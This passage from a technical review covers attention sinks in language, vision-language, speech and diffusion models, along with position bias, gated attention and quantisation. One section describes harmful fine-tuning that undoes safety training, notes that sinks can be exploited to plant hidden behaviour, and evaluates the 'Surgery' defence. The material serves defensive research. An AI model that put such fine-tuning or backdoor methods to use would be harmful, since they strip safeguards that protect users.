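### Position bias with and without biased training data

Wu and colleagues tested these predictions in small attention-only networks followed by a classifier. Each input contained eight labelled items and a query, and the network had to give the label of an item that matched the query. To isolate the effect of position, they put identical items at two positions, gave the correct label to one and then the other, and compared the network's accuracy. Each comparison used 10,000 sequences per arrangement and five training runs.

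In the first experiment, the matching item was equally likely to be in any position during training. The networks still favoured earlier items, and adding layers strengthened this preference whichever position encoding they used. ALiBi's penalty weakened it more than rotary embeddings did. Since the training data had no position bias, the preference must come from the architecture or from how the networks learn.

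In the second experiment, the matching item was always either first or last during training. Two-layer networks with a causal mask but no position encoding learned to favour only the first position. Networks with rotary or absolute position encodings learned to favour both ends and did worst in the middle. This U-shaped pattern did not appear when the training data had no position bias, or favoured only the first, middle or last position. MIT News' *Unpacking the bias of large language models* reports the U-shape without mentioning that it depended on the training data, which makes the architecture seem more responsible than the paper's results suggest.

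The experiments demonstrate an order effect, because accuracy depends on where the answer is. The networks developed sinks at the first token, but Wu and colleagues did not remove them to see whether the preference for early items changed, so the experiments do not show whether the sinks cause the effect.

### Why influence does not collapse onto the first token

If content really converged on the first token, deep language models would ignore almost everything else they read. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, attribute the discrepancy to the residual stream, which Wu and colleagues left out of their theorem. They describe each layer as a mixture of a token's existing content and what attention adds:

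$$R^{(t)}=(1-\lambda_t)\,I+\lambda_t A^{(t)}$$

Here *I* leaves every token unchanged, and $\lambda_t$ is the relative strength of attention in layer *t*. Later tokens keep some influence if the sum of these strengths stays finite as layers are added, but influence still converges on the first token if the sum grows without limit.

The three-token example shows the effect of both the residual stream and a sink. In the table, a layer with a residual stream adds the attention output to the token's existing content. In the last two rows, there is also a start token before the text, with a value vector of zero, and every token gives it 90% of its attention. Each token spreads the other 10% evenly, as before.

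| Model | Share from token 1 (%) | Token 2 (%) | Token 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, attention only | 61.1 | 27.8 | 11.1 |
| 10 layers, attention only | 99.8 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 2 layers, residual stream | 31.9 | 23.6 | 44.4 |
| 10 layers, residual stream | 90.5 | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| 2 layers, residual stream and sink | 6.0 | 5.7 | 88.2 |
| 10 layers, residual stream and sink | 27.9 | 18.6 | 53.5 |

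With ten layers, the sink reduces the first text token's share from 90.5% to 27.9%. Heavy attention to an empty start token therefore limits the influence of early text on later text, as the over-mixing account predicts. The example ignores feed-forward networks and gives all heads the same attention pattern, so only the direction of the effect applies to real models.

Herasimchyk and colleagues compared their theory with ten language models of 3 to 176 billion parameters. They measured each input token's influence by how much a small change in its embedding changes the probability of the predicted next token, averaged over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens. The measured profiles were broad and often U-shaped, with more influence at both ends of the text than in the middle. They scored each of the theory's predictions by how far the predicted influence would have to move, on average, to match the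 measured profile, as a fraction of the text's length. Across 30 combinations of models and text collections, this distance was 0.62 for attention alone, 0.60 with a fixed half weight for the residual stream, and 0.09 with strengths measured in each layer.

For the five models with ALiBi, the prediction used only the mask, the distance penalty and the measured strength of attention. It included no learned attention scores and therefore no sink, yet its distance from the measured profile was only 0.02 to 0.15. A sink therefore does not seem necessary to explain the extra influence of early text in these models. A sink may still affect the profile indirectly, because heads that attend to a token with a short value vector produce small outputs, which lowers the measured strength of attention.

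In the same study, Herasimchyk and colleagues also changed the strength of attention directly by rescaling its output in six models. In all 24 comparisons, influence shifted towards the start or the end of the text as predicted. This is good evidence about how influence spreads, but they did not test whether that spread makes a model worse at retrieving information.

### Order effects in ranking, judging and retrieval

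Wu told MIT News that position bias can be "extremely harmful" in ranking and information retrieval. The article gives the example of a lawyer using a model to search a 30-page affidavit for a phrase, which the model is more likely to find if it is on the first or last pages. The warning is plausible, but it is an extrapolation from small networks trained on an artificial task.

Wu and colleagues also cite earlier studies of language models. Some found that models retrieve information less accurately from the middle of a long input than from either end. Others found that shuffling the worked examples in a prompt can make answers significantly worse, even if the examples are interchangeable. These studies show effects of order but don't test the sink, because the first token of the prompt stays the same when passages or examples move.

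The same applies when a model judges pairs of answers. Researchers can show each pair in both orders and check whether the same answer wins. Suppose the same answer wins in 70 of 100 pairs, whichever answer is shown first wins both times in 20, and whichever is shown second wins both times in 10. Order then decides 30% of the comparisons, although the model chooses the first answer only 55% of the time overall. Preferences for early and recent text can offset each other in the average, so a figure near 50% does not show that order has no effect.

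In multiple-choice tests, researchers have to vary the labels and the order of the options separately. If the first option is always labelled A, a bias towards the letter A cannot be distinguished from a bias towards the first position. In ranking tasks, they have to test each candidate at several positions so that they do not mistake a bias towards both ends of the list for a bias towards the start.

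Document embeddings raise a different problem, because the order of a document's text normally carries meaning that shuffling would destroy. An embedding model turns a document into a single vector, often by taking the last token's hidden state or averaging the hidden states of all tokens. Averaging can favour early text more than using the last token does. In the two-layer example without a residual stream, the last token draws 61% of its content from token 1, but the average over all three tokens draws 79%, because the first two tokens contain a larger share of token 1 than the last token does. Researchers could measure this effect in a real model by moving one sentence within otherwise identical documents and comparing how well a query about that sentence retrieves each version.

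None of these designs isolates the sink. A direct test would change only the first token's attention weights or value vector while keeping the candidates in the same order, then repeat this with the order reversed. If the intervention shrank the gap in results between the two orders without reducing overall accuracy, the sink would be at least partly responsible for the order effect.

### Reordering and its costs

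The most direct remedy is to run the model with the candidates in different orders and average the results. For two answers, this doubles the computation. Ten candidates have about 3.6 million possible orders, so a practical method has to use a sample of them. Ten rotations of the list put every candidate in every position once and require ten times the original computation, but most candidates keep the same neighbours.

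Averaging treats candidates more fairly but does not make any single run more accurate. If the model overlooks a relevant passage whenever it is in the middle, most of the ten runs will miss it. Reordering is also unsuitable for a conversation, a contract or a medical history, where the order is part of the meaning. Putting the most important passage first or last avoids the extra runs, but an earlier step must have identified that passage.

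Another option is to shorten the input. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used AT2 to find the passages that had most influenced a first answer, removed the others and had the model answer again. This improved answers on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each depend on two passages among several irrelevant ones. The extra computation is mainly for generating the second answer. However, removing irrelevant text could help for reasons unrelated to position. The method could also delete evidence the model needs if the model overlooked it the first time.

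Changing the architecture also has trade-offs. A stronger distance penalty reduces the preference for early text by favouring recent text, so it can replace one order effect with another. In the theory of Wu and colleagues, using fewer layers also weakens the bias towards early text, but they note that depth matters for what a model can represent.

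## Images, other kinds of sequence and fine-tuning on new domains

A decoder trained on text can process images or speech if another network first converts them into vectors like those it uses for words. In the models studied so far, the first token remains an attention sink, and some later tokens become sinks too. These later sinks contribute little to the output, and weakening them sometimes improves accuracy. A model can do badly on unfamiliar data simply because it has learned too little about that kind of data, so low accuracy alone is not evidence of a problem with the sink.

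### Sinks among image patches

In a typical vision-language model, an image encoder divides a picture into patches and computes a vector for each one. A small network called a projector then converts these vectors into the decoder's format. The decoder receives a single sequence of system instructions, image patches and the user's question, in that order, so the first token is text.

Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *See What You Are Told*, examined how text tokens in vision-language models attend to the image. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, which uses Llama-2 as its decoder, text tokens attended to relevant image patches, such as those showing a banana for the word "banana". They also gave large weights to a few irrelevant patches, mostly in the background. The irrelevant patches were the same whichever word was attending.

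The irrelevant patches had massive activations in entries 1415 and 2533 of their hidden states, as the start token does. Kang and colleagues used these entries to identify the sinks. For a hidden state *x* with *D* entries, they calculated

$$\phi(x)=\max_{d\in\{1415,\,2533\}}\frac{|x_d|}{\sqrt{\frac1D\sum_{k=1}^{D}x_k^2}}$$

and counted a patch as a visual sink if the result was at least 20. With 4,096 entries, this means that a single entry accounts for about a tenth of the hidden state's squared length.

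Because the entries match, the decoder probably marks these patches with the mechanism it learned from text. It is less clear why particular patches trigger it. The image encoder may make some patches unusual before they reach the decoder, since Fesser and colleagues found that patches become the main sinks in the deeper layers of several vision transformers.

### Whether visual sinks weaken grounding

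A vision-language model needs visual grounding: its answers should depend on what the image shows. Attention to empty background patches could weaken grounding by leaving less attention for informative ones. To test what the visual sinks contribute, Kang and colleagues stopped text tokens from attending to them. Performance barely changed, whereas blocking attention to the same number of random patches reduced it considerably.

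The start token was still available in this test and could absorb much of the attention freed by blocking the visual sinks. Suppose that a head gives 0.6 of its attention to the start token, 0.2 to visual sinks and 0.2 to all other tokens. Blocking the visual sinks raises the other tokens' share to only 0.25, but blocking the start token as well would raise it to 1. The result therefore shows that the model can do without its visual sinks, but leaves open whether it can do without any sinks.

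Kang and colleagues also developed Visual Attention Redistribution (VAR), which moves attention from sinks to the rest of the image without further training. VAR selects heads that give at least 20% of their attention to the image, with most of that going to ordinary patches. In those heads, VAR takes 60% of the weight on every sink, including the start token, and divides it among the ordinary patches in proportion to their existing weights.

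For example, a head might give 0.50 of its attention to the start token, 0.05 to visual sinks, 0.35 to ordinary patches and 0.10 to other text. VAR moves 0.33 from the start token and visual sinks to the ordinary patches, with most of it coming from the start token. The ordinary patches' share rises to 0.68, which nearly doubles the image's contribution to the head's output.

The table gives some results before and after this change. GQA and VizWiz contain questions about images, POPE contains questions about whether particular objects are present, and MMVP tests visual understanding. CHAIR measures how often descriptions mention objects that are not in the image, so a lower score is better.

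| Model | GQA | VizWiz | POPE accuracy | MMVP | CHAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.0 → 63.5 | 50.0 → 53.7 | 84.8 → 85.9 | 3.3 → 9.3 | 45.0 → 43.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 64.5 → 64.7 | 65.4 → 67.7 | 87.5 → 88.2 | 52.1 → 55.6 | 30.5 → 30.1 |
| InternVL2-8B | 63.2 → 63.5 | 63.0 → 65.1 | 87.8 → 88.6 | 51.3 → 56.7 | 32.4 → 31.8 |

The gains are consistent but mostly small. The result on MMHal-Bench, another hallucination test, is hard to interpret because Qwen2-VL-7B's overall score rose from 2.41 to 4.09, while the share of answers with hallucinations fell only from 44.1% to 43.5%.

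Su and colleagues state in their survey that attention sinks make hallucinations worse. The results for VAR support a weaker claim. VAR strengthens heads that already use the image, which could improve grounding even if the sink had caused none of the original errors.

Redistributing the attention on sinks in every head can also break a model. When Kang and colleagues did this in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model could no longer generate answers and scored zero on three benchmarks. The no-op account predicts this kind of failure, since many heads would start adding information when they should be idle.

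### Giving the first token information about the prompt

Under the causal mask, the first token carries no information about the image or the question. A visual sink can carry such information, since an image patch can attend to the instructions and patches before it.

Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, changed the causal mask so that the start token could collect information from the prompt. In one chosen layer, while the model processes the prompt, the start token can attend to all *n* tokens. Its attention output changes from its own value vector to

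$$o_1=\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_{1,j}\,v_j$$

All other tokens keep the ordinary mask, as does the start token in all remaining layers. Later layers process the start token's altered hidden state as usual, so their keys and values for that token depend on the prompt.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the start token's hidden state identified the prompt by comparing it with the average hidden state of the other tokens in each of 500 prompts. At each model's best layer, the closest match was the correct prompt 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by chance.

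The table gives average scores over four benchmarks for each type of input. In both columns, the prompt included an instruction to reason step by step.

| Model | Input | Ordinary mask | BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Images and text | 72.62 | 74.27 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Images and text | 77.26 | 78.62 |
| Gemma-3-4B | Images and text | 66.96 | 68.25 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Images and text | 72.69 | 73.88 |
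| Llama-3.1-8B | Text | 56.20 | 60.86 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Text | 68.03 | 70.78 |

Llama's gain is large partly because it is measured against step-by-step prompting, which made the model worse at reading comprehension and at questions asked in conversation. Using the better of direct and step-by-step prompting for each benchmark gives the ordinary model an average of 59.72 and reduces the gain to about 1.1 points.

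The method helped most on tests of reasoning and general understanding. On MMStar and M3CoT, all four vision-language models gained between 1.4 and 2.9 points over step-by-step prompting. On POPE, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 1.2, so there is little evidence that the method reduces object hallucination. Zhu and colleagues note that an earlier study, OutRo, found that relaxing the mask alone brought only marginal gains on questions about video and sound.

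The altered start token's share of attention also fell, by 52 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B but only 2 points in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen, most of the freed attention went to the question and instructions. Llama still gained more from the method, so freeing attention cannot fully explain the gains.

These experiments show that information placed in the first token can affect later tokens, but not that this information caused the improvement. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate its effect from that of the shift in attention. One way to separate the two would be to give the start token a summary of a different prompt. If accuracy still improved, the content of the summary could not be the reason.

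### Speech, time series and biological sequences

Speech models provide clearer evidence that extra sinks can do harm. *Mitigating Attention Sinks and Massive Activations in Audio-Visual Speech Recognition with LLMs* (Anand, Cappellazzo and colleagues, 2025) studies Llama decoders that transcribe speech from sound, lip movements or both. Encoders turn the recordings into vectors, and the system averages neighbouring vectors to shorten the decoder's input.

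The start token was already a sink before the decoder was fine-tuned for speech. During fine-tuning, new sinks appeared at tokens with little meaning, such as the instructions and the markers around the audio and video. Anand and colleagues suggest that the model uses these tokens because they appear in every training example. Similarly, in Gu and colleagues' small text models, a constant token near the start of each chunk became the sink.

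The hidden states of the new sinks pointed in nearly the same direction as the start token's. When Anand and colleagues rotated these hidden states towards those of nearby ordinary tokens, without changing their length, the sinks and their massive activations disappeared. Rotating an ordinary token's hidden state towards the start token's made that token a sink. Direction therefore helps cause sinks in these models, as it appears to in text models.

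They then added a penalty to the training loss to keep other tokens from pointing in the start token's direction:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{speech}}+\lambda\cdot\operatorname{mean}_{\ell,i}\cos^2\!\big(h_i^{(\ell)},h_1^{(\ell)}\big)$$

Here $h_i^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state of token *i* in layer *ℓ*. The mean covers every token except the first and every layer except the first and last. The table shows the percentage of words that Llama-3.2-3B transcribed incorrectly.

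| Input | Vectors averaged into one | Ordinary fine-tuning (%) | With the penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 | 2.62 | 2.61 |
| Sound | 16 | 4.83 | 3.91 |
| Sound | 32 | 12.92 | 11.50 |
| Lip movements | 1 (no averaging) | 25.84 | 25.63 |
| Lip movements | 5 | 45.19 | 34.08 |
| Both | 16 sound, 5 video | 4.15 | 3.72 |

The results for lip movements help separate the effect of the sinks from an ordinary loss of accuracy. Averaging five vectors into one raised the error rate by 19 points with ordinary fine-tuning, but only 8 points with the penalty. Those 8 points probably come from visual detail that averaging destroys. The penalty made almost no difference when the input kept most of its detail.

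The penalty affects every token's hidden state, so weakening the sinks may not account for the whole improvement. Another method, which redistributes attention from the extra sinks but leaves their massive activations in place, reduced errors much less, from 12.92% to 12.81% in the sound test with the most compression. Anand and colleagues chose the penalty's strength by comparing results for three values, so the gains may be smaller on new data.

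Evidence from time series is weaker. *FLUID* (2026), which describes a transformer for irregularly timed measurements, reports that a gate lowered attention to the initial nodes from 0.255 to 0.249 on data from a machine bearing. The change is very small and the model is not a language decoder, so the result is little evidence of whether decoder-only models form the same sink on time series.

A decoder that uses rotary embeddings and treats each DNA letter as a token would often encounter long runs of the same token. If a sequence started with such a run, the first token might lose its distinct hidden state, as it does when a text model receives copies of one word. Proteins and robot controls have different token patterns, so researchers would need to measure sinks in those models separately.

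### Moving sinks in diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with a sequence of masked tokens and fill it in over many steps, rather than generating text from left to right. Their attention runs in both directions. Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, found sinks in three such models, but the sinks often changed position during generation.

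In LLaDA-8B, sinks formed at punctuation, spaces and end markers, and tended to move right as the model filled in successive blocks of text. In Dream-7B, which its developers initialised from a left-to-right model, sinks often started at the last masked token and moved left. Sinks in MMaDA-8B mostly stayed in place.

Rulli and colleagues' definition of a sink requires a token's average incoming attention weight to exceed that of the other tokens by 3. As written, no token could meet it, because an average weight cannot exceed 1, so the threshold must refer to a score on a different scale. The main finding does not depend on this threshold, because the movement is visible in the attention maps and a second study found it with another measure.

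In *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models*, Myrzakhan, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated the average position of the sinks at each step and how much it varied during generation. The variance was orders of magnitude larger in LLaDA and Dream than in Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, whose sinks stayed near the start of the sequence.

Rulli and colleagues found that masking the sinks only slightly reduced the performance of the diffusion models they tested. They suggest this is because the models fill in only their most confident predictions at each step, and because tokens have more ways to exchange information without a causal mask. Removing the first token can reduce the performance of a left-to-right model far more.

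Myrzakhan and colleagues used this difference when pruning models, which sets less important weights to zero. They gave sink tokens less influence on which weights were removed. With half of LLaDA's weights removed, this raised the average score over eight benchmarks from 52.70 to 53.18 with one pruning method and from 52.34 to 52.36 with another. The unpruned model scored 57.93, so the sinks explain very little of the damage from pruning.

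Image generators can lack a first-token sink. *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that in Stable Diffusion 3 the first position was the strongest sink in less than 0.1% of cases, and that interventions on it did not reduce image quality.

### Fine-tuning on a narrower domain

Fine-tuning does not usually seem to remove the first-token sink, which persisted in Llama models through instruction training and training on speech. Sink rates also vary little between ordinary kinds of text, so there is no strong reason to expect a new subject, such as law or medicine, to weaken the sink by itself. The new sinks in the speech models suggest that a fixed prompt format could affect sinks more than the subject does.

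A fine-tuned model may still get worse at other tasks because it has lost some of what it learned in earlier training. To test whether the sink is involved, researchers could copy the first token's keys and values from the original model into the fine-tuned one. With a fixed start token, these are the same for every prompt, so they would need to be copied only once. If accuracy recovered, changes to the sink would be at least partly responsible. The test could miss some damage, because fine-tuning also changes the queries that have to match the copied keys.

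Zhu and colleagues tested whether a more informative start token helps fine-tuning. They fine-tuned three models on logic and reading questions, with and without their change to the mask. Accuracy was higher with the change in all six comparisons. The largest difference was on 651 logic questions, where Llama-3.1-8B scored 53.61% with the change and 50.54% without it, a difference of about 20 correct answers. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

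### Using the sink to limit harmful fine-tuning

When companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, even a few harmful examples can undo the model's safety training. Attackers can also exploit attention sinks to plant hidden behaviour in a model. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead use sinks to make harmful fine-tuning less effective.

They first find the token that receives the most attention over all heads, which is usually the first. A head's sink value α is the average weight that the other tokens give to it. For each head *h*, they compare this value on harmful prompts followed by harmful answers with its value on harmful prompts followed by refusals:

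$$d_h=\alpha_h(\text{harmful answers})-\alpha_h(\text{refusals})$$

They call the result the head's sink divergence. It is positive if the head attends more to the sink on harmful answers. During fine-tuning, Surgery adds a penalty for every head with a positive divergence:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\frac{\lambda}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{h\in\mathcal H}\max(0,d_h)$$

Here $\mathcal H$ is the set of all heads. A head with sink values of 0.62 on harmful answers and 0.55 on refusals adds 0.07 to the sum, while a head with values of 0.40 and 0.50 adds nothing. The company needs its own examples of harmful answers and refusals to calculate the penalty, but it does not have to identify the harmful examples in the customer's data.

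In the main test, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on 1,000 examples, 90% of them mathematics problems and 10% harmful. The harmful score is the percentage of answers to new malicious requests that an automatic classifier judged unsafe.

| Model | Harmful score, ordinary fine-tuning | Harmful score, Surgery | Mathematics accuracy, ordinary fine-tuning | Mathematics accuracy, Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
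| Llama3-8B | 27.6 | 8.9 | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| Gemma2-9B | 27.3 | 8.2 | 77.0 | 77.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 27.3 | 11.3 | 90.7 | 89.7 |

On each model, Surgery had the lowest harmful score of the defences tested. On Llama, the closest competitor, Lisa, scored 14.8 with slightly better mathematics accuracy. On Gemma, SafeGrad was nearly as safe, at 9.5, and 3.3 points more accurate. Surgery also worked on two harmful test sets not used in training. It added about three minutes to an eleven-minute training run.

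The evidence that sinks cause harmful behaviour is weaker than the evidence that the defence works. In one set of models, the number of heads with positive divergence rose only from 553 to 580 as the harmful share of the training data rose from zero to half. Liu and colleagues conclude that switching off such heads makes a model less harmful, but they state the opposite in one sentence of their description of the experiment.

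Surgery may also work partly as extra safety training. Even without harmful examples in the customer's data, it lowered Llama's harmful score from 15.1 to 5.5. Adding 10% harmful examples raised the score by 12.5 points with ordinary fine-tuning and by 3.4 points with Surgery, so the method also limits what the model learns from them. But its penalty trains the model to process harmful answers and refusals differently, and a penalty based on another internal difference might have a similar effect.

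Answer length is another possible confound. If the refusals are shorter than the harmful answers, a head that spreads its attention evenly will have a higher sink value on the refusals, regardless of their content. Repeating the experiment with answers of equal length, and with a penalty on attention to an ordinary token, would show how much of the benefit depends on the sink.

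## Model designs that avoid first-token attention

An attention sink lets a head add almost nothing to a token's hidden state, even though softmax makes the head's weights sum to 1. Designers can also give heads this option with a special token that absorbs attention, an extra term in the softmax denominator, or a gate that can multiply the head's output by a number close to zero. Gates and learned extra terms can remove most of the attention to the first token, and in controlled comparisons, models with these changes predict text as well as ordinary models or slightly better. Gates also help when developers extend a model to longer texts. It is less clear how these designs affect repetition, order effects and the way models handle a missing start token.

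### Extra terms in the denominator

Let $s_{ij}$ be the score that token *i* gives to token *j*. With an extra term $E_i$ in the denominator, the attention weight becomes

$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{E_i+\sum_{m=1}^{i}\exp(s_{im})}$$

| Design | Extra term $E_i$ | What the extra term adds to the output |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0 | Nothing |
| Sink token with key $k_s$ | $\exp(q_i\cdot k_s/\sqrt d)$ | The sink token's weighted value vector |
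| Extra 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Learned score $b_h$ for head *h* | $\exp(b_h)$ | Nothing |

Suppose none of ten tokens is useful to a head, and the head gives each a score of −5. The exponentials of the scores add up to 0.067. Ordinary softmax divides each exponential by this sum, so each token gets a weight of 0.1 and the weights add up to 1, however low the scores are. Adding 1 to the denominator reduces the total weight to 0.067/1.067 = 0.063. If the added term is instead the exponential of a learned score of 3, it is about 20, and the total weight is 0.003.

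The blog post *Attention Is Off By One* (Miller, 2023) describes the lack of an extra 1 in the softmax denominator as a bug in the attention formula. Adding the 1 lets a head turn itself off, but longer texts require lower scores for this to work. If 1,000 tokens each have a score of −5, their weights add up to 0.87 with the extra 1, and to 0.25 if a learned score of 3 contributes e³ to the denominator instead. A head that relies on the first token to turn itself off also needs lower scores on the other tokens as the text gets longer.

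### Sink tokens and the extra 1 in small models

Xiao and colleagues trained three models with 160 million parameters: an ordinary one, one with the extra 1, and one with a learned sink token at the start of every training sequence. They followed the Pythia training recipe with a smaller batch, which comes to about 75 billion tokens at Pythia's usual sequence length of 2,048. The table gives each model's perplexity on a book with a 1,024-token cache that includes varying numbers of initial tokens.

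| Model | No initial tokens | One | Two | Four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| Extra 1 | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
| Sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

The three models predict equally well with four initial tokens in the cache, so neither change makes the model worse. The model with a sink token needs only that token instead of four initial tokens.

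The extra 1 did not fully replace the sink. Xiao and colleagues treat it as a token with an all-zero key and value in front of the text, but they do not state whether the table counts this token as an initial token. If so, the perplexity of 29,214 comes from removing the extra 1 from a model that had learned to rely on it. If not, the model failed even with the extra 1 in place. Either way, perplexity improved as the cache kept more of the opening text, so the model still used ordinary tokens as sinks.

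A sink token moves attention to a known position instead of removing it. Xiao and colleagues compared attention maps rather than sink rates and found that the model attended strongly to its sink token in every layer. Scores on two sets of science questions and a test of physical reasoning rose by 0.4 to 1.0 points. These gains mean little because the score on the harder science questions was 19.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers.

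### Gates on the output

A gate leaves the softmax formula alone and scales what the head returns:

$$o_i'=o_i\odot\sigma(x_iW_g)$$

Here $o_i$ is the head's output for token *i*, $x_i$ is that token's normalised hidden state, and $W_g$ is a learned matrix. If the sigmoid σ returns 0.01 for every entry, the head adds only 1% of $o_i$, whichever tokens it attends to.

A gate on a head's output can have exactly the same effect as a sink. If a head gives 0.9 of its weight to a first token whose value vector is zero, it returns a tenth of the weighted average of the other value vectors. Multiplying the output of a head that ignores the first token by a gate of 0.1 gives the same result. But the model calculates the gate separately from the attention scores, so the gate can close in a text of any length.

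*Gated Attention for Large Language Models* compares gates in a model with 15 billion parameters (2.54 billion active per token) trained on 400 billion tokens. The percentages in the table are average attention weights, not sink rates. Each activation figure is the largest value in a layer, averaged over all layers.

| Gate | Attention to the first token (%) | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
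| None | 46.7 | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On the output, one number per entry | 4.8 | 94 | 5.761 |
| On the output, one number per head | 7.3 | 98 | 5.792 |
| On the output, shared by all heads | 30.1 | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors | 29.7 | 125 | 5.820 |
| On the output, the same for every input | 36.4 | 471 | 5.917 |
| On the output, never below 0.5 | 45.1 | 892 | 5.900 |

The sink almost disappears only when each head has its own gate, the gate depends on the current token, and the gate can close. A gate that always lets through at least half of the head's output cannot turn the head off, and the first token keeps nearly all of its attention. This strongly supports the no-op account, because the models differ in little except how far the gate can close.

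Removing the sink does not explain most of the improvement in perplexity. The first token gets 7.3% of the attention in the model with one gate value per head and 30.1% in the model with a shared gate, yet their perplexities differ by only 0.009. The gate that cannot close achieves almost half of the best gate's improvement. The study attributes part of the gain to nonlinearity. Without a gate, the value matrix and the head's final transformation are two linear steps in a row, which can do no more than a single matrix. A gate between them lets the head compute functions that one matrix cannot.

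Gates also make training more stable. When a 48-layer model with 1.7 billion parameters was trained on 1 trillion tokens at a learning rate of 0.008, training failed without a gate, but the gated model reached a perplexity of 7.078. The ungated model reached 7.363 at a lower learning rate. The benefit is smaller when the ungated model's settings are well chosen. In a 28-layer model of the same size trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, the gate lowered perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130 and raised the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 59.1 to 59.6. The gate adds less than 2% to the running time.

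Attention maps remain an unreliable measure of influence in models with gated attention. A word can receive 90% of the attention from a head whose gate lets through only 1% of its output, so an analysis of influence has to include the gate as well as the value vectors.

### Sinks in other places

A gated model may still have sinks even if its first token receives little attention. In the vision transformers that Fesser and colleagues trained, gates reduced no-op sinks from 0.25 per image to zero but increased broadcast sinks from 0.09 to 3.80.

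They then added a separate pathway for shared information. It computes a weighted average over all image patches and adds it to each patch, with a gate that controls how much each patch receives. On an artificial task, the model did not use this pathway and kept using a sink until a penalty discouraged attention from adding the same update to every token.

| Vision transformer | No-op sinks per image | Broadcast sinks per image | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
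|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.09 | 60.2 |
| Gate | 0.00 | 3.80 | 61.0 |
| Gate, shared pathway and penalty | 0.03 | 0.53 | 60.6 |

Reducing the number of sinks does not always improve a model. Using the shared pathway and penalty without a gate reduced broadcast sinks to 0.04 per image, but accuracy fell to 54.9%.

The same shift may be weaker in a decoder-only model because its first token cannot receive information from later ones. Later tokens can still gather information from earlier ones and pass it to the tokens after them. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, the last layer of the gated model attended to individual tokens more strongly than that of the ordinary model, so researchers should look for sinks at every position.

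### Normalising each head's output

Li and colleagues, who traced the sink to the unusually variable attention output of the first token, proposed a remedy for that difference. Their head-wise RMSNorm rescales every head's output to a standard size before the final transformation:

$$\hat o_i=\frac{o_i}{\text{RMS}(o_i)}\odot\lambda$$

RMS is the root mean square of the output's entries, and λ is a learned scaling vector that all heads share. They trained eight models with 152 million parameters on 20 billion tokens each, four with the change and four without. The change lowered validation loss from 2.781 to 2.742, which reduces perplexity by about 4%. The ratio of the first token's largest entry to its average entry fell from 83 to 34. Attention to the first token also dropped sharply, but they show this only in a graph and give no sink rate.

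Normalising a head's output should prevent the usual no-op, in which the head attends to the first token and adds almost nothing because that token's value vector is short. For example, the outputs (0.01, 0.02) and (1, 2) become identical after normalisation. This could be why first-token attention weakens. It also challenges the view that heads must be able to return almost nothing, since the model improved without that ability. However, a head could still add very little if its final transformation shrinks one direction almost to zero and its output points in that direction.

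Li and colleagues propose models with billions of parameters as the next step. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* had already applied RMSNorm to each head's output in its 15-billion-parameter model, and perplexity fell from 6.026 to 5.847. This is evidence that the change also improves prediction at a larger scale, but the paper doesn't report first-token attention for this version.

### Designs in released models

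At least two open model families released in 2025 use one of these designs. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares them with two models that do not.

| Model | Design | First token |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | Ordinary softmax | Strong sink, with activations above 1,000 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary softmax | Sink and massive activations |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | Learned term in the denominator | No massive activations |
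| Qwen3-Next | Gate on the output | Weaker sink, with no activation above 38.5 |

Qiu and colleagues write that the learned term in gpt-oss effectively removes sinks from text tokens, but in the caption to the same measurements they describe all four models as having sinks to varying degrees. They averaged attention over all layers, which could hide a few strong sink heads.

In Llama-type models, a massive activation gives the first token an almost constant key. gpt-oss gets a similar constant directly from a learned score, which may be why it has no massive activations. Comparing the four models cannot prove this, because they differ in many other ways. The small models of Gu and colleagues provide better evidence, because their first-token sink disappeared when the only change was an added key whose value vector is zero.

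Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3-235B-A22B, which uses ordinary softmax, in the same year as another model that uses a gate. The team also led Qiu and colleagues' study and *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, so much of the evidence for gates in large language models comes from a developer that has adopted them. Outsiders cannot tell which design a closed model uses unless its developer publishes it.

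### Quantisation and the remaining outliers

Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, which saves memory and can speed up computation. Extreme values make it less accurate. Suppose a 4-bit format has 15 equally spaced levels, scaled to fit the largest number. For the values 0.3, −0.8 and 1.2, the levels are 0.17 apart, so the values become 0.34, −0.86 and 1.2. If a fourth value is 1,000, the levels are 143 apart and the three small values all become 0. With 8 bits, the levels are still about 8 apart if the maximum is 1,000, but they are 0.3 apart if it is 38.5, the maximum in Qwen3-Next.

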